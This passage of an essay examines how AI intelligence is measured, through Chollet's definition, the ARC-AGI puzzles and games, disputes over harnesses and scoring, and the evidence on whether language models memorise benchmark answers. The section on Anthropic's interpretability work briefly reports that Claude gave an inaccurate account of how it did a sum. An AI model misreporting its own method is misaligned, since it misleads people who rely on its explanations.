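His 2019 definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills takes account of what a system already knows and how much it practises. In simplified form, each task contributes this much to the measure:

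skill × difficulty of generalisation ÷ (priors + experience)

- Skill is how well the system ends up performing the task.
- Difficulty of generalisation is how far the test goes beyond what the system has practised.
- Priors are the relevant knowledge that the system started with, such as rules its programmers wrote.
- Experience is the relevant information that it gained through practice.

The full measure averages this over a range of tasks, and its formula has no term for computation. If two people become equally good at a card game, one after ten games and the other after ten thousand, the first learned more efficiently. A chess engine has enormous skill, but it scores low because either its designers gave it a lot of chess knowledge or it played millions of games against itself. Chollet objected that on most AI tests, developers could reach almost any level of skill by supplying enough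 priors or training data.

### The first puzzles and the first winners

Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, along with his definition of intelligence. Each puzzle in the first version, ARC-AGI-1, typically shows three pairs of coloured grids, and the same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, with two attempts to get every cell right.

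Each example in one of the public puzzles is a pair of grids. The first has green lines on a black background. The second has the same lines, but every black area they enclose is yellow. An area with a gap in its border stays black. Anyone who notices this rule can colour in a new grid straight away.

Every puzzle has its own rule, so remembering the answer to one doesn't give the answer to another. The rules use only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the ideas of objects, inside and outside, and small numbers, which children typically have before age four. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

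The design did less to stop brute force. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the paper that introduces the latest version, reports that 913 teams competed on ARC-AGI-1 in 2020 and that the winner solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by brute-force program search. Such a program combines operations from a hand-written library, runs each combination on the example grids and keeps those that produce the right outputs. A library of 100 operations would give it 100 million sequences of four to try. "Find the enclosed areas" followed by "paint them yellow" would solve the puzzle with the green lines, if someone had put both operations in the library. Chollet's formula counts the library as priors, so much of the credit for the 20% belongs to whoever wrote the library.

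In 2024, entrants reached 53.5% with test-time training, in which a neural network adjusts its parameters on each puzzle's examples before answering. This is closer to what Chollet had in mind because the network learns from a few examples, though it has usually also learned a lot in pre-training.

CompressARC, a later system by Liao and Gu, uses no pre-training. It starts as a random network with only 76,000 parameters and trains only on the puzzle it is about to answer. Chollet and colleagues report that it solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, taking about 20 minutes per puzzle on a single graphics card. It can't have memorised the answers, because it has never seen another puzzle, and it doesn't go through lists of candidates. Its score is modest, but it shows that some ARC puzzles can be solved without brute force, memorisation or scale.

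### Reasoning models and what they cost

*ARC-AGI-3* reports that language models answering without a chain of thought did badly on ARC-AGI-1 and still did in March 2026. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was the first to do well, in December 2024. A preview version scored 75% at $200 a puzzle and 88% at more than $1,000 a puzzle, according to *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), a forum post. People spend about 30 seconds on each puzzle, so it was reasonable to suspect that o3 had used an enormous amount of calculation in place of insight.

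Less than a year later, Google's Gemini 3 Pro also scored 75%, at 49 cents a puzzle. Price is a poor measure of how much a model searches, because it also depends on the hardware and the seller. But the 400-fold drop shows that a machine doesn't need $200 worth of computation to reach that score.

The length of a chain of thought can mislead in the same way. Chollet and colleagues mention a puzzle that Gemini 3 Pro solved with 96 tokens of reasoning. Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version of the model that reasons for longer, used 138,000. Anyone who saw only the second attempt might conclude that the puzzle required a huge search.

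ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the format but combined several rules in one puzzle, and people needed about five minutes per puzzle. The best contest entry that year scored 24% at 20 cents a puzzle. In December the leading commercial model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6% at $2.20 a puzzle, according to ARC Prize (2025). The company Poetiq added a refinement loop to Gemini 3 Pro that has the model propose a solution, check it and revise it. This extra trial and error raised the model's score from 31% to 54% and its cost per puzzle from 81 cents to about $31. By the following July, Claude Opus 5 had scored 90.4% without Poetiq's loop, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

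### Practice on similar puzzles

By then the organisers no longer fully trusted the first two versions. They had kept the official test puzzles secret, but those puzzles resembled the public ones. A developer could have a model invent and solve similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically, and train the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of such puzzles, the model would have practised on something similar to most of the secret ones.

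Their evidence came from testing Gemini 3 Deep Think. The test software presents each grid as rows of digits, without mentioning ARC or colours. Yet the model's reasoning included the text "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." Those are the colours that ARC assigns to 3 and 6. Even someone who knew the ten ARC colours but not their order would have only a 1 in 90 chance of guessing both correctly, so the model was almost certainly trained on ARC data.

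A model could easily have picked up the colour code from the public puzzles, which are there for people to practise on, so this doesn't show that it had seen any of the secret ones. Chollet and colleagues say they can't tell whether the overlap is accidental or intentional, or measure how much it raises scores.

Their objection would apply even if no test puzzle had leaked, unlike the usual charge of contamination. It follows from Chollet's formula, which counts practice as experience. Under that formula, a child who solves a puzzle after seeing three examples has shown more intelligence than a model that solves it after training on a million similar ones. The model may still be very good at such puzzles, including new ones.

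### How ARC-AGI-3 counts moves

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the static puzzles with small games. The player sees a 64 × 64 grid in up to 16 colours and has at most seven controls, including an undo key and a click on any cell. Nobody explains what the controls do or how to win. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one public game, LS20, in which the player has to turn a symbol until it matches a target and deliver it before running out of energy. Players also have to discover that each refuelling station works only once.

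Random play almost never solves a level. The designers' limit was one success in 10,000 tries, though they allowed more on the first level of a game, which serves as a tutorial. They also made the secret games different from the public ones, so that practising on the public ones would help less.

The score depends on action efficiency, which compares the number of moves the AI makes with a human baseline:

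level score = (human moves ÷ AI moves)², up to a maximum of 115%

If people need 10 moves to finish a level and an AI needs 20, the AI scores (10 ÷ 20)² = 25%. If it needs 100, it scores 1%. Without the square it would score 50% and 10%, which the designers thought too generous to inefficient play. (The paper's text gives the maximum as 115%, but its printed formula would allow 132%.) To save money, ARC Prize's official tests stop an AI once it has used five times the human number of moves on a level, so the AI that needed 100 moves would score nothing.

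Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first contributes 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15. A model that matches the human baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3) ÷ 15 = 40%. The overall score is the average over all games.

ARC Prize had ten members of the public try each game and set the human baseline for each level at roughly the median number of moves among those who completed it. It says humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten finished each one. A typical person may still score below 100%, because many people fail to finish and others take more moves than the baseline. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's records that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI had an interest in a low figure, but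 the scoring rule makes an average well below 100% plausible.

### Search inside the model's head

The score counts only moves made in the game. It leaves out reasoning, calculations with software tools and retries inside the model, so it penalises trial and error in the game but not search done while reasoning. The same is true of Legg and Hutter's measure.

Zeng and colleagues built a harness, also called Schema, that takes full advantage of this. It works in four steps:

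1. The model writes a program that predicts how the screen will change after each move.
2. The harness replays all the moves so far, reports any that the program predicts wrongly, and lets the model correct it.
3. The harness searches inside the program for a series of moves that reaches a goal. It can use breadth-first search, which tries every single move, then every pair of moves, and so on.
4. It plays the series in the real game, one move at a time, and stops as soon as a prediction fails.

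With this harness, Claude Fable 5 scored 99.2% on the 25 public games and used 57% as many moves as the human baseline. In Anthropic's own coding software, it scored 58.7%.

Step 3 can be literal brute force. On the fifth level of LS20, Claude Opus 4.8 took 65 moves with the search and 233 without it. But the search helps only if the program has the rules right. Zeng and colleagues removed one part of the harness at a time and tested Opus 4.8 on the ten games with the longest human baselines. The score fell from 72.9% to 59.2% without the search, and to 52.4% when the harness no longer stopped after a wrong prediction. These systems have to discover the rules from a few dozen or a few hundred moves, whereas Deep Blue was given the rules of chess by its designers.

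So the score measures how much experience a system needs, as Chollet's formula requires. It doesn't measure how much the system searches. A critic who, like Newell and Simon, links intelligence to avoiding search could object that a high scorer may have done a vast amount of hidden calculation. Zeng and colleagues' result also comes only from the public games, which are easier than the secret ones and which anyone designing a harness can study.

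### From under 1% to a quarrel over memory

When the test came out in March, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Part of the reason may be that the official software gives the model 4,096 numbers, while a person playing the games looks at a picture.

Banwait (2026), in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, tested this with Gemini 3.1 Pro on the first level of LS20. The model used more than 200 moves without finishing when it was given only the numbers. It finished in 12 to 24 moves when it was given a picture, and in 6 when it could also write code. He ran only one trial, so the exact figures mean little, but the difference is large.

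ARC Prize had argued in March that the format wasn't what held models back. In a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% by itself and 97.1% with a harness from Duke University, although it received the same numbers both times. But the harness let the model run Python code on its records of the game, which could have helped it make sense of the numbers. The result shows that a model can overcome the format with help, which is compatible with Banwait's explanation.

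ARC Prize used the same experiment to explain why it would allow no harness on its official leaderboard. The Duke harness, designed with three public games in mind, greatly improved results on one game but left Opus 4.6 at 0% on another. *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* describes a more extreme case, in which ARC Prize deliberately built as much human intelligence as it could into a harness. That harness scored 95.3% on the public games when official scores were under 1%. Scores like these reflect the skill of the people who wrote the harness.

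In July, OpenAI raised a different objection, this time to the official test software. Its model GPT-5.6 Sol had an official score of 7.8%, although it had finished the video game Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI found that the software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the software also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI reran the public games, keeping the private reasoning and summarising old material instead of deleting it. Sol's score on those games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

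ARC Prize replied that it used one standard set-up without provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. That is a good reason to keep such a set-up, but the Duke experiment doesn't support the set-up, because the Duke harness contained ideas about how to play, while OpenAI's two settings contain nothing about the games. ARC Prize had predicted in March that general improvements to harnesses would become part of the models' own interfaces, as had already happened with the chain of thought.

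Around the beginning of June, ARC Prize also rewrote the instructions in its standard set-up to invite models to carry notes forward. It didn't retest the six earlier models because that would have cost about $40,000, according to posts collected in *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. The March and summer scores are therefore not strictly comparable.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it on the 55 semi-private games with both its Standard harness and the new Provider Adapter, which has OpenAI's two settings. It repeated the test at six levels of reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks before replying.

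| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

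The score depends far more on memory than on reasoning effort. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even at the lowest effort setting. Without it, the score at "none" was twice the score at "low". This may be because a model with its private reasoning switched off reasons in its visible replies instead, and the Standard harness lets it keep those replies.

These figures are also evidence against the idea that Astra won by doing more search in its private reasoning, since giving it more private reasoning barely helped. Astra may still have done a lot of calculation, because the run with reasoning set to "none" was the most expensive of the six that used the adapter. The best run cost about $342 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted and $5 more for each one they finished.

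Which harness is fairer depends on the comparison. Comparisons with people should use the adapter, because the human testers could remember their own reasoning and, like Astra with the adapter, couldn't run code. The Standard harness tests whether a model can decide for itself what to write down, which ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to do. That skill is useful, but we wouldn't usually call a person unintelligent for lacking it.

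Models should be compared using the same harness, or at least each developer's equivalent. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%, which is still an enormous improvement in a few months.

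Some of the other criticisms were weaker. Live Science said rival developers couldn't access the adapter, but TNW notes that it uses documented features any developer can call, and ARC Prize publishes its testing software. Both outlets reported that a draft sent to journalists gave Astra's score as 98.6%. ARC Prize's table lists that score at maximum effort, so OpenAI appears to have switched to the best of six runs, though the difference is too small to matter here.

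Even Astra's lower score, 62.7% on the semi-private games, is impressive, because OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games, which are easier.

### The expectation that failed

With the adapter, Astra at maximum effort used an average of 51.7% fewer moves per level than the human baseline, although ARC Prize had predicted that AI would need many more moves than people. The foundation says its prediction still holds for brute-force approaches. In the 2025 preview contest, for example, the two best entries tried as many moves as they could in the hope of hitting a winning combination, and the winner scored 12.58%. The leading language models instead tend either to miss how a game works or to understand it and then play about as efficiently as people.

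Astra's notes suggest how it managed this. It invented a shorthand for each game to record where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make next. One note, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", is an instruction to change the lengths of two coloured mechanisms in order. Notes don't always show how a model reached its decisions, but these describe rules and plans, which a system that was just trying moves wouldn't need.

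Other developers soon caught up. The scores below are from ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists models up to 20 November 2026. The top three ARC-AGI-3 scores are probably from the Provider Adapter, so Astra's 99.9% is the score to compare them with.

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.00% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
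| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.82% |
| Muse Spark Open | 89.0% | 57.5% | 0.42% |

The lower four models do well on the puzzles but fail almost completely at the games. We would expect this if dense practice had raised their puzzle scores, as the organisers suspected. But the games also require exploration and a good memory, so a model could be good at the puzzles without such practice and still be bad at the games. In either case, a score of 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 is now poor evidence that a model can cope with an unfamiliar task of another kind.

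The leading models may have practised for the games too, since the format has been public since March and ARC Prize can keep its own games secret but can't inspect what a developer trains on. Testing the models on unfamiliar games in a different format helps to check this. Zeng and colleagues tried Astra on the 21 public games of DiG-bench, an August 2026 benchmark whose games consist of short strings of letters, numbers and symbols. The player has to discover hidden rules and loses lives for wrong answers. With a basic harness, Astra won 11 games at medium effort, 16 at high and 19 at maximum. Practice on coloured grids wouldn't obviously help with these games, so Astra's skill at discovering rules seems to extend beyond ARC. More reasoning improved the results here, unlike on ARC-AGI-3 with the adapter.

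### Why the organisers don't call it AGI

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill that a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It says that Astra has met the bar set by ARC-AGI-3, but gives two reasons why this isn't enough to call it AGI. The games are narrow in scope and format. They are also deterministic and closed-ended, so the same move in the same situation always has the same effect, and every level has a definite goal. Most of what people learn to do is less predictable and less clearly defined. A new employee, for example, may have to work out what a good result would be, and may get different reactions to the same suggestion on different days. ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to TNW.

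These are evidential objections, and better tests could answer them. In December 2024, Chollet also said that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for regular humans but hard for AI. By that standard, the organisers should now be looking for another such task. They say they are considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves AI. Neither is easy for regular humans, so failing such a test might only show that a machine can't do something most people can't do either.

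## The objection that the answers are memorised

Remembering old answers doesn't help with a new ARC puzzle, but it can help with most other tests. School mathematics, programming exercises and exam questions repeat the same patterns thousands of times, and a language model has read far more of them than any student. When the model answers one correctly, a critic can say that it remembered the answer instead of working it out.

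### Answers, templates and procedures

Suppose a model is asked how many loaves a baker sells in a day if she sells 12 in the morning and twice as many in the afternoon. It might print 36 because its training data contained this exact question and its answer, which is verbatim recall. It might have stored a pattern for such questions ("x, then twice as many") and put in the numbers to get 12 + 24, which is template recall. Or it might have learned a procedure that works out how the quantities in a problem relate to each other, whatever the relation is, and then calculates the answer.

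On the evidential reading, the objection holds only if the model fails on other cases. Verbatim recall fully supports it, because a model that has only stored "36" can't help a baker who sells 15 loaves. Template recall supports a narrower objection, that the model will handle any number of loaves but fail on a problem that needs steps it has no template for. A learned procedure doesn't support the objection, even if the model needed a million examples to learn it. Those examples would count against the model's efficiency in Chollet's formula, but they don't make the model less likely to solve the next problem.

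The line between a template and a procedure isn't sharp. The column method for addition is a kind of template, but it works for any two numbers, and we don't say that a child who uses it has memorised the sums. The important things are the range of problems a method covers and how much practice it took to learn. Nwadike and colleagues imagine a model that has seen three problems in the style of GSM8K, a benchmark of about 8,500 primary-school word problems. It may have to reason through the fourth. A model that has seen 10,000 may solve the next one by something like muscle memory.

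Some questions can only be answered from memory. For example, Nwadike and colleagues quote a test item whose answer is the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. Nobody could derive the name "appeal to ignorance" from the question, so a model that recalls it has the knowledge the item tests. The objection applies only to tests meant to measure the ability to work something out.

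### How much a model can store

You often can't tell from a model's output whether it memorised the answer or worked it out. A model that prints the 31 digits of 2^100 may have seen them before or done the multiplication. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures memory by compression. The better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits someone with the model needs to write that text down, and the number of bits saved is an estimate of how much information the model holds about the text.

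Morris and colleagues trained small models on random sequences to separate memory from general knowledge. Each token came from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it carried 11 bits. No rule connected a token to the ones before it, so a model could predict a sequence only by memorising it. As they enlarged the dataset, the total amount memorised rose and then stopped at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

They also give an example of a real model, with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text. If the same capacity applies to it, then:

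- 8 billion parameters × 3.6 bits = 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes;
- 28.8 billion bits ÷ 15 trillion tokens ≈ 0.002 bits per token.

English carries about one bit per character, by the estimate Shieber used, and a token is about four characters long, so a token carries about 4 bits. At that rate, the model could store only about one in 2,000 of the tokens it was trained on, even if it stored nothing else, which means it can't be a lookup table of its training data.

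But the model could easily store a benchmark such as GSM8K, which has 1,319 test questions. If each question and its worked solution take up 200 tokens, the whole set comes to about a million bits, or 130 kilobytes, less than 0.004% of the model's capacity. The average of 0.002 bits per token doesn't rule this out, because a model is much more likely to memorise a passage that appears hundreds of times on the web than one that appears once, and people copy popular benchmarks widely.

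The figure of 3.6 bits is uncertain, since Morris and colleagues measured it on models with at most 20 million parameters. They mention an earlier estimate of about 2 bits, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only 0.78 for another family of small networks. Neither estimate changes the conclusion, because even at 0.78 bits per parameter the 8-billion-parameter model could store the benchmark several thousand times over. The size of the model matters more than the exact figure. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a trillion-parameter model could store a lot of text, but still only about 6% of the same training text.

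Morris and colleagues then trained models on ordinary web text after removing duplicates. Once there was more text than a model could hold, it memorised less about individual passages and began to predict new text better. They suggest that a full memory forces the model to share information between passages. With enough text, the models completed passages from their training data no more often than passages they had never seen, so even a word-for-word completion wasn't evidence that a model had memorised the passage. This result doesn't cover benchmark questions with many copies online, because those duplicates remain in the training text.

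The storage argument therefore refutes the general claim that a language model just looks up what it has read, but it doesn't rule out that the model has memorised a particular test.

### Changing the question

A perturbation test changes a known question in a controlled way. A model that has memorised the answer should keep giving it when the question's meaning changes, and may fail when only the wording does. A model that works the answer out should change its answer when the meaning changes and keep it when only the wording does.

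| Change to the problem | Right answer | Verbatim recall | Template recall | General procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New wording, same meaning | 36 | Fails if it no longer recognises the question | 36 | 36 |
| 12 loaves become 15 | 45 | 36 | 45 | 45 |
| "Twice as many" becomes "half as many" | 18 | 36 | 36, if it applies the old template | 18 |
| "Five of the loaves were smaller than usual" | 36 | 36, if it still recognises the question | 31, if its template subtracts | 36 |

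Rewording a question is the weaker test, because a model could remember the gist of it, as people do. Changing the numbers is a good test for verbatim recall, but it can't show whether the model is filling in a memorised template or applying a general procedure. To distinguish between those, the tester has to change the steps needed to solve the problem.

The specific wrong answer also matters. If the correct answer is 45, a response of 36 probably comes from memory, while 44 is probably a miscalculation. A plain accuracy score doesn't distinguish between the two.

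### GSM-Symbolic and its critics

In the best-known perturbation test, *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. They also made harder versions with extra clauses, and a set called NoOp with added remarks that sound relevant but don't affect the answer. They tested 25 models, including these five.

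| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two more clauses | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B (instruction-tuned) | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% | 28.3% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

In one NoOp question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 190, but Llama 3 8B and OpenAI's o1-mini both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models couldn't do genuine logical reasoning and instead tried to replicate reasoning steps from their training data.

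This paper's main result is strong evidence against verbatim recall, although people often cite it as proof that language models memorise. A model that had only stored the old answers would have got nearly every question wrong once the numbers changed. Gemma 2 fell from 87% to 79%, so stored answers can account for only a small part of its score. The other two columns are better evidence for template recall, at least in small models. Two more clauses make a problem harder for anyone, but a solver that makes only occasional mistakes shouldn't drop from 80.7% to 37.5%, and o1-preview didn't drop at all.

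Even the small declines in the second column may not be real. Phi-3.5-mini, for example, scored 88% on the original questions and averaged 82.1% over the 50 sets of variants. But its scores on those sets had a standard deviation of 3.4 points, so the original score is only about 1.7 standard deviations above the average. A set that favourable would turn up by luck about once in 25 draws. The paper's significance test treated the score on the 100 originals as exact. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations*, argued that the test should allow for chance in both sets of questions. Mirzadeh and colleagues don't accept this assumption, but they acknowledge in an appendix that their results are not statistically significant under it.

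All 25 models answered the same 100 original questions, so if those questions happened to be easier than their variants, every model would benefit. That could explain why 21 of the 25 did better on the originals, which looks like too many for luck. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) reports that the variants contain larger numbers, which might make them harder, although the Apple team had tried to keep the ranges close. Długosz and colleagues re-ran 20 of the open models with a statistical method that allows for some questions being harder than others. Only 8 showed a significant change, and the size of the numbers was enough to explain it in half of those. Five of the 8 also lost the effect under each of four other prompt formats.

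A non-significant result doesn't prove there was no effect, because 100 original questions are too few to detect a small one. Still, showing that models can't reason would take better evidence than these small declines.

The NoOp result is harder to dismiss because the declines are so large. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that many of the added remarks weren't irrelevant. Apple hadn't released its NoOp questions, so the post's experiment used Claude Opus 4.6 to write similar ones. With all of them included, GPT-4o and two Claude models showed declines similar to those Apple reported. GPT-5.5 then judged only 117 of the 945 remarks to be truly irrelevant. It rejected, for example, a remark that three of a basketball player's baskets "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers", which could change his total. On the remaining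 117, accuracy fell by at most two points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

GPT-4o was also in Apple's study, so progress since 2024 can't be the whole explanation. If the new questions resemble Apple's, many of the original failures may have been reasonable readings of badly written questions. A reader might think the small kiwis are mentioned because they shouldn't be counted. But the filter is a weakness, because one language model, GPT-5.5, decided which remarks were fair to other models. If GPT-5.5 tends to call the same remarks ambiguous that mislead language models, the filter would remove the effect whether or not the models were at fault. Having people judge which remarks are ambiguous would settle this.

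### Changing the rules

A more demanding test changes the rules of a familiar task so that the usual method gives a wrong answer. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4 and other models to add in base 9, to follow a version of Python that counts list items from one instead of zero, and to judge chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped. In base 9, 35 + 46 is 82 because a column carries at nine, but a model that adds in base 10 as usual will get 81.

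The models generally did better than chance on the altered versions but much worse than on the ordinary ones. Wu and colleagues also asked simpler questions to check that the models had understood the altered rules. The results suggest that the models had some general skill but also relied on habits that worked only under the usual conditions. It was fair to criticise models for this in 2023, although people are also slower and less accurate in base 9, which they never practise.

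The games in ARC-AGI-3 are a harder test of a similar kind, and memorised solutions would not easily explain GPT-6 Astra's results on the secret games.

### Tests on newer models

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, tested three reasoning models from 2025 with both kinds of change. DeepSeek made these models by training smaller models on the output of its R1. The researchers chose school problems that a model had answered correctly without writing any reasoning in at least one of ten attempts. Memorisation is suspected in these cases because an immediate correct answer could come from memory or from a calculation inside the network.

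The researchers changed one number in each problem so that the correct answer changed too. In English, the largest model gave the old answer to 32% of the altered problems when it had to reply at once, and to 20% when it could write out its reasoning. When they changed only the wording, it answered 81% correctly at once and 99% with reasoning.

These figures overstate the role of memory. About a tenth of the alterations left the answer unchanged, which could account for half of the 20%. The model also had ten chances to hit the old number by accident. And since Liu and colleagues picked problems that the model had solved at least once in ten attempts, some of its failures on the reworded versions may be bad luck. Even so, memory probably explains some of the immediate answers, and the model relied on it less when it could calculate before answering.

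On competition problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, the same models rarely had the right answer early in their reasoning. A model that had memorised the answers could have given them straight away, so this result is evidence against memorisation.

A November 2026 study shows how easily a tester can mistake something else for memory. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) tested eight language models on pairs of sentences. The model has to say whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, so guessing is right a third of the time. They then deleted all the nouns, which often makes a pair impossible for people to judge. On MNLI, a widely used set of such pairs, the accuracy of the open model Qwen3.8-27B fell from 89% to about 68%, still about twice the score from guessing.

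Talman and Chatzikyriakidis checked the test items against public training data from the OLMo family of models, and found no link between an item's text being in that data and how well the models did on it. This counts against the idea that the model recognised the old items from what was left, because the models should then have done better on items whose text was in their training data. On ANLI, a similar test written to fool language models, Qwen fell from 75% to about 45%, although far more of ANLI's source text was in the OLMo data.

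A shortcut explains the models' accuracy without nouns better than memorisation does. The people who wrote MNLI's contradictions often used words such as "not" and "never", which remain when the nouns are removed. When the researchers instead kept only nouns and verbs, which removed these cues, the three models that had done best without nouns lost more accuracy on items that had contained the cues than on other items. On newly written items, which none of the models could have memorised, all eight also kept more of their accuracy when the items contained MNLI's cues than when they did not.

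A model that gives the same answer after the question has lost its meaning may be relying on a cue instead of a memory. This also doesn't show that the model can't do the task properly. The models got 93% to 98% of the new cue-free items right when the nouns were left in. The evidence on MNLI itself is weaker for the commercial models, whose training data is secret, and Talman and Chatzikyriakidis don't rule out that some of them had memorised MNLI.

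### What researchers have found inside models

Researchers use perturbation tests to infer a system's method from its answers, but they can sometimes look for the method directly. The clearest case is a very small network that Neel Nanda and colleagues analysed in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). The network learned addition modulo 113, which works like adding hours on a 113-hour clock. It trained on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums.

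It soon got every training sum right and nearly all the others wrong, as a memoriser would. Much later in training, it began to get the others right too. Nanda and colleagues worked out how. The network turns each number into an angle, combines the angles of a and b, and gives each possible answer c a score made up of terms of this form:

cos(2πk(a + b − c) ÷ 113)

A term reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. The network uses five values of k, because a single value wouldn't separate the right answer clearly enough from its neighbours. With k = 14, an answer that is off by one still scores 0.71, but with k = 52 it scores −0.97.

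The change was less sudden than it looked. The general method had been developing for thousands of rounds of training while the network still relied on stored answers, and its score on new sums rose sharply only as those answers faded. Training included a penalty on large parameters, which favours a compact method over a long list of stored answers. The experiment shows that the usual training process can produce a real procedure from examples, but a network that can only add is much simpler than a chatbot.

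Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced how a full-sized model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, does addition. To add 36 and 59, the model uses two paths at once. One estimates the total. The other uses only the last digits and retrieves from a memorised table that 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5. Together they produce 95. The table covers only 100 pairs of digits, and children memorise much the same one. The model also used this table in other tasks, such as working out the year of a journal issue from its volume number. When asked how it had done the sum, Claude described the school method of carrying the one, which it had not used.

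Claude has memorised the table, but uses it in a method that works for sums it has never seen. Someone who found only the table might have concluded that Claude just looks up its answers.

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Laura Ruis and colleagues estimated how much each of 5 million training documents had influenced the answers of two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. The most influential documents contained the answer for 55% of factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. For simple mathematical problems, such as finding the slope of a line, the figures were 7% and zero, although the answers did appear elsewhere in the sample.

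A document that influenced a model's work on one slope problem also tended to influence its work on slope problems with different numbers. Many of these documents showed how to do the calculation, in words or in code. We would expect this if the models had learned a method, or at least a flexible template, from many demonstrations. But the 5 million documents were only a small part of the training data, and the problems were easy, so we can't infer from this result how a current model produces a research-level proof.

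### Memory in human experts

Defenders of AI often reply that human experts also depend on memory, and experts do depend on it heavily. People count the patterns a chess master has stored in memory as part of the master's skill.

In 1973, the psychologists William Chase and Herbert Simon gave chess players a perturbation test. They showed the players a position for a few seconds and asked them to rebuild it. A master did far better than weaker players on positions from real games, but lost nearly all of that advantage when the pieces stood on random squares. A drop in performance on unfamiliar material shows that someone uses patterns, but they can still be very skilled wherever those patterns apply, as the master was at chess.

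People also fall back on templates when they should think. Mirzadeh and colleagues may be right that a schoolchild with real mathematical understanding wouldn't vary so much between versions of a question, but schoolchildren do make mistakes much like the one about the kiwis. Around 1980, researchers in Grenoble asked 97 primary-school pupils how old the captain is if his ship carries 26 sheep and 10 goats. Most combined the two numbers and gave an age.

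The comparison has limits, because people don't excuse every use of memory in each other. An examiner will mark down a student who recites a proof perfectly but can't say what happens when one condition changes, because she hasn't understood it. By the same standard, a machine's use of memory is no objection if it can also answer the altered question, but it is a serious one if the machine can't and somebody has claimed that it could.

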